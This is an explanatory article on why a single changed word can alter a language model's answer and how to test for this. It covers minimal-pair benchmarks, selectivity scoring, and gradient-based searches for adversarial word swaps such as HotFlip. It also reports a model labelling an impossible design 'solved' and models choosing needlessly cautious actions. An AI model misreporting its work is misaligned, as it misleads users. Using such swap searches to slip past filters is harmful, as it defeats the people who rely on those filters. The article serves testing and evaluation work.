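# Why one changed word can break a fluent language model, and how to test for it

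## How a model's answer can depend on one word

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models write grammatical prose on almost any subject, but changing one word in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In other cases, the answer stays the same when the changed word should have altered it. Researchers study both problems by changing one word of the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, and comparing the answers.

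### From text to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the average English token as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spaces and capitals affect the split, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. Tokens tend to be smaller in other languages. For example, in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Each token then becomes a list of numbers that a neural network can compute with, so two spellings that a person would hardly tell apart can enter the network as different inputs.

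From these inputs the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four possible next words.

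| Next word | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The system still has to pick one token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same prompt and the same probabilities always give the same text. Most systems sample instead, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by probability. At temperature 1 it picks "the" about a third of the time, and at temperature 0.1 only one time in twenty. This matters for testing because a sampled answer can change between two runs of the same prompt.

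The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it produces a special token that marks the end. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable next token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, which makes a helpful continuation more probable but doesn't change this procedure. The model uses every word of the prompt to calculate the scores of every token that follows, so changing one word can change the answer if it shifts those scores enough.

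### Why fluency is weak evidence

A very crude model can produce fluent text. In *Language Models*, a lecture for beginners, Danqi Chen (2026) puts all 826,842 words of Shakespeare in one cup and draws from it at random, which gives real words in a meaningless order. Chen then gives every word its own cup, which holds only the words that follow it somewhere in Shakespeare, and draws each new word from the previous word's cup. This can produce "my good sooth i know not", which passes for Shakespeare even though no cup records whether a sentence is true.

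Modern models use far more context than the previous word, and they learn many facts because facts help to predict text. Fluency is still easier to achieve than accuracy. Chen used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to continue a sentence about a coding course. The output included a founder's name, university post and teaching career, almost all of it invented.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason for hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For each person, 364 false birthday sentences are as grammatical as the true one. Suppose we use the probabilities a model assigns to statements to sort a mixture of them, half valid and half false. Kalai and colleagues prove that when the model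 generates text, its rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

That bound applies to models that have only had their first stage of training, on raw text. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing improves the score. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates. A confident tone is therefore not much better evidence that an answer is right than good grammar is.

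Missing facts explain only some of the errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Their illustration describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The word "not" rules out Einstein, but training text links him with relativity so often that a model may name him anyway. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent when the model had to give only the name. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

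This result is more worrying for a user, because testing the model's factual knowledge would not have caught the error. Hu and colleagues' theory of it is less convincing than the experiment. The theory assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to what needs explaining.

### Two kinds of edit and two kinds of failure

Adding "do not" to the instruction "Put the plate in the sink" reverses the right response. This is a decisive edit, a small change of wording that changes the right answer. Replacing "plate" with "dish" is ordinarily a harmless edit, meaning that the wording changes slightly but the right answer stays the same.

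A model can fail on each. It is under-sensitive if it keeps its old answer after a decisive edit, and so puts the plate in the sink regardless. It is over-sensitive if it changes its answer after a harmless edit, and so handles the plate correctly but fumbles the dish. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, state this formally. Write $f$ for the model's answer, $O$ for the true answer, $x$ for an input that the model gets right and $x'$ for the edited version:

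- Over-sensitive, which they call "fickle": $f(x') \neq f(x)$ although $O(x') = O(x)$.
- Under-sensitive, which they call "obstinate": $f(x') = f(x)$ although $O(x') \neq O(x)$.

One example uses a version of BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. It rated a pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates with 92 percent confidence. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question flipped the verdict. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" left the verdict unchanged and raised the confidence to nearly 98 percent. The same model can therefore change its answer when the meaning barely changes and keep its answer when the meaning is reversed, even on the same sentence.

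Newer models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions and compared the answers of eight models. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name some other city when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. In results from October 2026, the models repeated the old answer in 37 to 71 percent of the cases they had first got right. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 percent. People rarely ask such questions in earnest, and a reader might take the "not" for a mistake, so these rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use. But the six models with published weights (the numbers inside the network that are set by training) repeated the original answer more often when it had been more probable. One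 would hope for the reverse, since a model that has firmly stored a fact should be best able to exclude it.

A "not" can have an effect inside the model even when the model gets the answer wrong. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six small open-weight models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a negation and one without, and compared the scores of two possible endings. The negation moved the scores in the right direction in over 95 percent of pairs. But the right ending scored higher in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated sentences, compared with 92 to 97 percent of the sentences without a negation. One of the failures was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

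Both findings can hold, as an example with invented numbers shows. The log-odds of two answers is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and it is zero when they are equally likely. Suppose the log-odds favour "bird" by 4 in the plain sentence and adding "cannot" reduces that by 3. "Bird" still leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. Greedy decoding will print "bird" every time, and sampling between the two at temperature 1 will print it about 73% of the time. The most likely answer changes only when an edit pushes the log-odds past zero, so a large internal effect can leave the output unchanged, and a small one can reverse it if the two answers were almost equally likely.

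*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) tested synonyms and other small wording changes on π0 and π0.5, two models that steer a robot from camera images and written commands. Replacing "plate" with "dish" cut π0's success rate by 19 percentage points and π0.5's by 56. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, which is consistent with capital letters changing the tokens a model receives. Developers tune these models on a narrow set of commands, so there is little reason to expect drops this large from a general chatbot. But the results show that a harmless change, like the synonym in the sink example, can matter in practice.

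An edit is decisive if it changes the right answer to the question in its particular situation, and harmless if it does not. The amount of changed text does not show which kind an edit is. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of *Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats*, which becomes a different request when "sleeping" replaces "hunting". Knowing that two words are synonyms or opposites is not enough either. Chen and colleagues observe that "race" and "competition" are synonyms, but not in "the whole race of human kind". They also give a case where swapping a word for its opposite changes nothing, because "we should go out and have fun" implies some outdoor activity whether the weather is great or bad. Even replacing "plate" with "dish" is harmless only if there is no bowl on the table, since "dish" could refer to either.

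### Why "robustness" is ambiguous

Researchers often call a model robust when its answers stay the same under changes of wording. A program that prints "yes" to everything would get a perfect score by that measure, but it would fail on every decisive edit, where the answer should change. Any useful test therefore needs separate scores for harmless and decisive edits, especially since training that reduces one kind of failure can increase the other.

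In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed 50 programming problems step by step and ran the code that models wrote against the tests for the *original* problems. In one series they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min". When the problem kept its descriptive function name, only 54 percent of the programs failed the old tests, which counted as adapting to the change. The share that adapted correctly was probably lower, because broken code also fails those tests, and 8 to 15 percent of the problems went unsolved even before any edit. The models in that comparison were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer ones.

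In another series of tests, the researchers deleted words from the description. With 90 percent of it gone, about 85 percent of the programs still passed. The paper calls this over-robustness in one place and genuine robustness in another. Both descriptions are defensible. If the remaining function name makes the task clear, the model has coped well with a damaged prompt, but if it does not, the model has reproduced a familiar solution to an incompletely stated problem. Distinguishing these cases requires a judgement about what the right answer was, which the pass rate alone cannot provide.

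Ordinary test scores have the same problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, and accuracy is the share a model gets right. Since a benchmark usually words each question only one way, a model can have high accuracy and still be seriously under-sensitive. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested would have looked close to perfect on the plain sentences alone.

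Results can also depend on reasoning mode, a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The final answer continues from those steps, so a decisive word has more chances to affect it. However, Ismailov and Asanova found no significant difference on their word swaps between the reasoning and ordinary versions of the 2025 models. This was one study of older models on one kind of task, so it is still worth recording the setting with every result.

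### The order of work

Someone deciding whether to rely on a language model should first test it on the intended task, using both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. If the model seems to fail, the tester should check whether the grader marked a right answer wrong or a sampled answer changed by chance, as it could on a second run of the same prompt. If the failure remains after those checks, the tester should look for its cause before attempting a repair, because a model that lacks a fact needs different treatment from one that has the fact but follows a more familiar association instead. After the repair, the tester runs both kinds of edit again, preferably on new examples. The decision whether to rely on the model comes last, and it applies only to that model, in that setting, on the kind of task tested.

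## Testing whether the answer changes when a decisive word changes

If you ask a question in only one version, you can't tell why a model got it right. In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. A model that takes this into account will answer "drive", but so will a model that recommends driving whatever the errand. You can tell them apart only by changing the decisive fact. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the first model will switch to "walk" and the second will still answer "drive".

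Two prompts form a minimal pair if they differ in one fact, usually one word, and have different right answers. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for testing language models. Researchers made small edits to questions from ten benchmarks they knew well, and these edits usually changed the right answer. The edited versions of one question form a contrast set. In one example, an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once" NASA picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events.

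The models of the time did much worse on the edited questions. On DROP, a benchmark of questions about numbers in a paragraph, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model answered every version correctly in only 39 percent of the sets. Gardner and colleagues lost only 0.4 to 6.8 points when they tested themselves on four of the benchmarks, using examples that other team members had written, so greater difficulty does not fully explain the models' drop. Most edits took one to three minutes to write, which makes this kind of test practical. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, though, because a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody tried.

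### Building the pairs

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs that is a good template for this test. Each pair describes an everyday choice between two actions, with an obvious cue, such as a short distance, that favours the convenient one. In the "Active" version, an unstated requirement rules out the convenient action, so the cautious action is right. In the "Removed" version, the requirement no longer applies and the convenient action is right. One pair differs only in replacing "couch" with "lamp", which changes the answer because a couch is too heavy to carry.

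The first step is to choose the fact that decides the answer and change only that. In CORE-100, the goal, the question, the names of the two actions and the format stay fixed, and the two versions differ in length by at most two words. Such pairs are hard to write. Li and colleagues had earlier written a looser set of 500 prompts, and only 4 of the 100 rewritten pairs they audited met the standard they later set for CORE-100. One of the looser pairs mentions a road trip in one version and a friend's birthday in the other. If a model changes its answer there, the tester can't tell which difference caused it.

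Next, people have to confirm that the edit reverses the right answer. Five trained raters judged each version of each scenario, and within a round no rater saw two versions of the same one. They chose an action, or answered "both", "depends" or "neither", and rated their own confidence and the naturalness of the text from 1 to 5. Two auditors then compared the versions side by side. A scenario entered the set only if it met all of these conditions:

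- At least four of the five raters agreed on the action, and at most one abstained.
- Their average confidence was at least 3.5.
- Both auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed.
- Average naturalness was at least 3.0.

Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. One of those rejected assumed that a jewellery shop can't replace a watch battery, but many can. Another wrongly assumed that household bleach can't be used to chlorinate a pool. Without this step, a model might have been marked as failing these pairs when its answer was correct. The naturalness rule is the weakest part of the procedure. Li and colleagues had planned a minimum of 4.0, but even the unedited texts averaged 3.96, and the planned rule would have excluded every scenario that met the other conditions. Some of the texts are therefore slightly stilted.

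A language model used to check test pairs may miss faulty ones that a person would catch. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that people had already judged. On the English pairs, three models chose between the two sentences and agreed with the human majority about 94 to 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But most of the pairs were sound, so a checker that approves nearly everything will score well. When people had rejected a pair's supposed answer, the models caught the problem only 9 to 20 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a single human judge. There were only 19 such pairs in English, and the models came closer to a single judge on a larger French set.

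Tang and Qu's second finding matters more for anyone building a test. They had a model rate each sentence separately and flagged the pairs where it did not rate the intended sentence higher. Among pairs that people considered sound, ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 points because it removed many questions that people get right and models get wrong. These pairs tested grammar, but the same bias could easily arise in tests of practical advice, since the checker and the model under test may make the same mistakes.

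The last step before testing is to freeze the set. Before running any model on a batch, Li and colleagues recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise, a tester who has seen the results can find a reason to drop pairs whose results they dislike. Gardner and colleagues also wrote their edits without using models, because a set written around one model's mistakes will exaggerate that model's weaknesses and miss those of others. For CORE-100, however, Claude helped draft the scenarios and was also one of the model families tested. People alone decided the right answers, and the two Claude models finished fourth and sixth of ten, so there is no sign of a large advantage.

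### Scoring the pairs

Li and colleagues asked each model to choose between two labelled options and ran every prompt seven times at temperature 0.7. Let $C$ be the cautious action. The two basic quantities are how often the model chooses it in each version:

$$p_A = P(C \mid \text{Active}), \qquad p_R = P(C \mid \text{Removed})$$

The first is a rate of right answers and the second is a rate of wrong ones. Selectivity is the difference between them:

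$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model has $S = 1$. A model that always chooses the cautious action has $p_A = p_R = 1$ and so $S = 0$, and a model that flips a coin also has $S = 0$. To put this on the familiar scale of accuracy, take the average of the two rates of right answers:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

Most tests of this kind of reasoning contain only Active questions, so they report $p_A$. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it shows how misleading that is:

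$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

On the right, $p_R$ is how often the model applies the requirement when it is absent, and $1 - p_A$ is how often the model misses the requirement when it is present. A one-sided test overstates performance when the first error is more common than the second, and understates performance when the second is more common.

Claude Opus 4.6 had $p_A = 1.00$ and $p_R = 0.18$, so a one-sided test would give it a perfect score. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91, so the one-sided score is 0.09 too high. GPT-5.4 had $p_A = 0.916$ and $p_R = 0.306$. Its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is 0.805, so its one-sided score is 0.111 too high. The models are 8 points apart on the one-sided score but about 10 points apart on balanced accuracy, where neither is close to perfect.

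### Results on CORE-100

The results are from July 2026 and use each provider's default reasoning settings. Newer models have since overtaken several of those in the table. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals for selectivity, and the last column shows how far $p_A$ exceeds balanced accuracy.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Balanced accuracy | Selectivity $S$ | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
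| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.876 [0.82 to 0.92] | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.921 | 0.843 [0.78 to 0.90] | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.913 | 0.826 [0.75 to 0.89] | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.908 | 0.816 [0.74 to 0.89] | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.897 | 0.795 [0.72 to 0.86] | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.857 | 0.714 [0.62 to 0.80] | 0.083 |
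| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.826 | 0.653 [0.58 to 0.72] | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.819 | 0.637 [0.56 to 0.71] | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.805 | 0.610 [0.52 to 0.70] | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.705 | 0.410 [0.31 to 0.51] | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.933 | 0.867 | – |

A one-sided test would have overstated the performance of all ten models and ranked them differently, with Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth and GPT-5.4 seventh instead of ninth. The exact order at the top means little, because the intervals of the first five models overlap. Narrowing those intervals would require more pairs, since more repeated runs would hardly help. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave the right answer all seven times on 95 percent of the prompts, and almost all its errors were equally stable.

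Nine models scored below the human raters, but the human score is optimistic because the same ratings decided which pairs entered the set. The rule that four of five raters must agree in both versions guarantees a human selectivity of at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even if the raters had trouble with many of the discarded candidates. Some raters also saw revised versions of scenarios they had already judged. A fair comparison would need raters who had no part in the selection, and they would probably score lower. Even with the optimistic figure, the intervals of the top four models include the human score of 0.867, so the results do not show that the best models were clearly worse than people.

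The averages combine two kinds of failure. Based on each model's most frequent answers, Claude Opus 4.6 switched correctly on 81 pairs and chose the cautious action in both versions of the other 19. GPT-5.4 switched correctly on 63, chose the cautious action both times on 29, and chose the convenient action both times on 8. Both failures are under-sensitive, since the answer stays the same when it should change, but staying cautious causes the user needless trouble, while sticking with the convenient action means giving advice that cannot work in one of the versions.

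The second kind occurs mostly when an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. On the 16 pairs of this type, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in 47 percent of its Active answers, compared with 100 percent for all the other types. A later experiment examines the car wash case more closely by varying the distance.

Li and colleagues also tried stating the requirement, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's share of correct Active answers from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-5.4's from 0.92 to 0.97. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light gray cover, had almost no effect on any model. So these models can generally use the requirement when the prompt states it, but they sometimes fail to work it out themselves.

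Gardner and colleagues used a stricter score, which counts a contrast set as right only if the model gets every version right. This score may add little information beyond average accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) argues that it should be compared with what an equally accurate model would achieve, since a model with few errors will get most pairs right anyway. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gives an example from published pairs of reviews. A DeepSeek model got 95.5 percent of the originals and 92.0 percent of the edited versions right. If its errors were independent, it would get both right in 87.9 percent of pairs, and it actually did so in 87.7 percent.

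Llama 4 Scout's most frequent answers on CORE-100 were right for 80 Active and 60 Removed versions. If its errors were independent, it would get both versions right in 48 pairs, but it did so in only 41. A model that leans towards one action gets only one version of a pair wrong, so its errors rarely coincide. Across all ten models, only one pair out of 1,000 was wrong in both versions. It is therefore best to report both accuracies and the number of pairs with each of the four possible outcomes, because these counts show which action the model leans towards.

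### Why a better prompt may not help

The same arithmetic applies to attempted repairs. An instruction that makes a model more cautious everywhere will raise $p_A$, which looks like an improvement on a one-sided test. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity, with a gain of 0.041 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. When GPT-5.4 was told to list the conditions, $p_A$ barely moved but $p_R$ rose by 0.049, so its selectivity fell by 0.044.

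The same instruction had seemed to help on the earlier, looser set. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs rose from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. For Llama 4 Scout, the share rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent overall but fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent on the questions where the requirement applied, which the instruction was meant to help with. The two sets differ in format, grading and the quality of their pairs, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

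A fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable, made the results worse. DeepSeek R1's $p_A$ stayed almost the same, but its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it chose the cautious action far more often when there was no need. A test with only Active questions would have missed this drop. Each instruction had only one wording and the study covered four models, so other prompts may work better, but anyone who claims that a prompt fixes this problem should show both rates.

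### One-word swaps in programming problems

Such tests seem easier to run on programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. Ismailov and Asanova took their 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and collected 11,853 answers from six models in July 2025. When they swapped a word such as "max" for "min", 54 percent of the programs failed the original problem's tests, which they counted as reacting to the change. The other 46 percent still passed.

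The function name supplied with each problem may have led models to the old solution, since a name that describes the original task can point to that solution even when the text asks for something else. Replacing it with the neutral name "solved" lowered the pass rate on swapped problems from 46 to 34 percent, which suggests that more programs had abandoned the old solution. The name also explains part of the models' success on descriptions with 90 percent of the words deleted. Without it, the typical pass rate on those descriptions fell from above 85 percent to 65 percent.

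The size of the word-swap effect is uncertain. The two overall pass rates imply a gap of 12 points, but the step-by-step results show only 3 to 6. Some of the drop may also come from broken code, which fails the old tests too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) uses a more informative design. It replaces the names in a program first with neutral placeholders and then with misleading names from another program, without changing the program's behaviour. This separates the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of adding a misleading one.

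The reasoning models did no better. On the word swaps, they passed the old tests 1.6 points more often than the others, an insignificant difference. In another series, which replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, they passed the old tests 4 points more often, so if anything they adapted less. But this comparison is weak. Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning models only with the neutral function name, which gave them less to anchor on. And only the Claude pair was the same model with and without reasoning. The other pairs were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

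The study also lacks most of the safeguards in CORE-100. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the edits and was instructed to change exactly one word subtly so that old solutions would fail. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the edited problems may still have been compatible with the old tests. A correct program could then pass those tests, and the study would count it as a failure to adapt.

Each problem received up to ten successive edits, and some later swaps undid earlier ones. The researchers stopped a series when it produced a duplicate description, but this check could miss a partial reversal. Because the edits were cumulative, 54 percent is not the rate for a single changed word. Pass rates kept falling with more edits, to below 30 percent for most of the ordinary models by the tenth, so the first swap probably had a weaker effect than the 54 percent figure suggests.

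Finally, solutions to LeetCode problems are all over the internet, so a model may be much more likely to give the old answer there than on a task it has never seen. The study is good evidence that familiarity with a problem can make a model ignore a changed word, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary programming work.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They made one mechanical change at a time to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and asked eight models to write tests for the edited code. In one example, the original program counts the distinct strings in a list, and the edited version skips the last string. For a list of ten different strings, the edited version should return 9, but GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected 10, the original program's answer.

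On average, 66.5 percent of the tests passed after edits that changed the program's behaviour. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, over 99 percent passed on the original program. This is much better evidence than a failed old test because it shows that the model's answer fitted the program before the edit. The drop from the starting level is less informative because Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests had all passed. The starting level was therefore 100 percent, and some decline was likely on any second attempt. After edits that preserved behaviour, the pass rate was 78.9 percent. The gap of about 12 points between the two kinds of edit better indicates the effect of changing the meaning, although the edits that preserved behaviour also changed more lines.

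Haroon and colleagues think the models were repeating patterns from their training data. But a program that reads ten strings and ignores the last one looks like a mistake, so a model may have written tests for what the programmer seemed to intend. That would still be an error, because the models were told to write tests that pass on the code provided, but a different one from failing to notice the edit.

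### Letting a program work out the new answer

In logic and engineering, a program can calculate the right answer to the edited question, so raters aren't needed. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) translated logic puzzles into formal notation, changed one operator, such as "to the right of" to "to the left of", and used a solver to find the new answer. Some of these edits change the final answer and some don't, so researchers can compare the two groups while keeping the kind of edit the same.

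On the FOLIO benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma3-27B, a small open model, was 3.6 points higher than on the unedited questions when the edit left the answer the same, and 23.3 points lower when the edit changed it. The model gave the old answer to 27.5 percent of the questions whose answer had changed. Some of these may be ordinary errors, because FOLIO has only three possible answers and a confused model will often give the old one by chance. On a second benchmark, made up of ordering puzzles, the rate was 13.1 percent and accuracy fell less. All seven models in the study were small, so the results are weak evidence about the leading systems.

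In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested much newer models in October 2026. They wrote engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks in which one number decides whether the design is physically possible. A model should solve the possible designs and reject the impossible ones. The two groups are separate random designs, not matched pairs, so this is a looser test than CORE-100, but the same scores apply. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones, for a selectivity of 1.

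Other models did far worse, and in opposite ways. In the main set of 38 impossible and 38 possible designs, GPT-6-Luna rejected 29 of the impossible ones but also 18 of the possible ones, for a selectivity of 0.29. Claude Opus 5 never rejected a possible design but caught only 10 of the impossible ones, for a selectivity of 0.26. A test with only impossible designs would have ranked GPT-6-Luna far ahead of Claude Opus 5, even though their selectivity was nearly the same.

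When Yang and Wang asked Claude Opus 5 for the maximum load or speed in separate questions, it was accurate every time, so its failures did not come from a lack of skill at the calculation. In some replies it wrote that the load exceeded the limit and then labelled the problem "solved". In a follow-up with new designs, they asked only whether the stated load or speed was possible. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, including designs it had accepted when asked for a full solution, and none of the possible ones. A tester should therefore use the exact prompt and answer format that the finished system will use, since a model can answer the simpler question correctly and still fail the actual task.

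## Testing whether the answer holds when a harmless word changes

A model can switch correctly between "couch" and "lamp" in a CORE-100 pair and still change its answer when "couch" becomes "sofa". Minimal pairs don't reveal this over-sensitivity, because every edit in them changes the correct answer. To find it, the tester has to choose harmless edits to try.

These edits can copy what users do by habit or accident. Tran's *perturber* (2026) lists 68 edits, most of them natural, such as dropping an apostrophe, using British spelling, doubling a space or confusing "their" with "there". The program applies exactly one edit at a time, because two studies that both report on "typos" may have changed the text in quite different ways.

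The other way is to search for the word that does the most damage. This matters if someone has a reason to break the system, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. But a high failure rate in such a search is weak evidence about ordinary use, since few people will happen to type the worst word.

### Searching for the worst word

Trying every replacement is slow. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 one-word edits, and the tester would have to run the model on each. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a shortcut that later methods still use. They applied it to classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories, and they needed access to the models' weights. The search has four steps:

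1. Run the original text through the model and compute the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right category.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss would change if the input moved slightly towards each possible word at each position.
3. For every possible swap, subtract the gradient for the current word from the gradient for its replacement.
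4. Make the swap with the largest difference and run the edited text. If the category hasn't changed, start again from the edited text.

Let $J$ be the loss, $a$ the current word at position $i$ and $b$ its replacement. The estimate in step 3 is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the gradient is 0.2 for "good" and 1.1 for "terrific". Replacing "good" with "terrific" would then raise the loss by an estimated 0.9, the difference between the two. Scoring all 600,000 swaps this way takes one forward and one backward run of the network. The estimate can be wrong because it extrapolates the loss in a straight line from the current text, and replacing a whole word is a large change. To find several swaps that work well together, Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the ten most promising edited texts at each step instead of only the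 best one.

"HotFlip" mostly tests changes to single characters. In one example, a classifier read a news report about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, which mentioned a "mood of optimism". It labelled the report world news with 57 percent confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it labelled the report science and technology with 95 percent confidence.

Whole words are harder to test because the swap that raises the loss most may also change the correct answer, as changing "good" to "bad" can. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements that were the same part of speech and that the model represented with similar numbers. They also left very common words, such as "the", unchanged. Under these rules, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2 percent of the film reviews that the classifier had got right. In one, a negative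 review said that the film's title was a good name for a movie, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive. Stricter rules about meaning leave fewer failures to find, so a failure rate from a search is hard to interpret without knowing which rules were used.

### How much damage each word can do

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured how often each word in a classifier's vocabulary can change the classifier's label for a sentence. They started with sentences that the classifier labeled correctly. For a word $w$, $\kappa(w)$ (kappa) is the share of these sentences whose label changes when $w$ replaces a single word at some position. For the whole classifier, $\rho$ (rho) is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which the word can't change the label at any position.

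A table makes the relation between them clear. Give each sentence a row and each word a column, and write 1 where the word can flip the sentence and 0 where it can't. Then $\kappa(w)$ is the average of one column, and $\rho$ is the share of zeros in the whole table. All columns have the same length, so the average of the whole table is the average of the column averages. For a vocabulary $V$ of $|V|$ words, this gives

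$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

For example, with four sentences and a two-word vocabulary, if "online" can flip three of the sentences and "table" can flip one, the words' kappas are 0.75 and 0.25. The mean is 0.5, so $\rho$ is also 0.5, which matches the four zeros among the eight cells.

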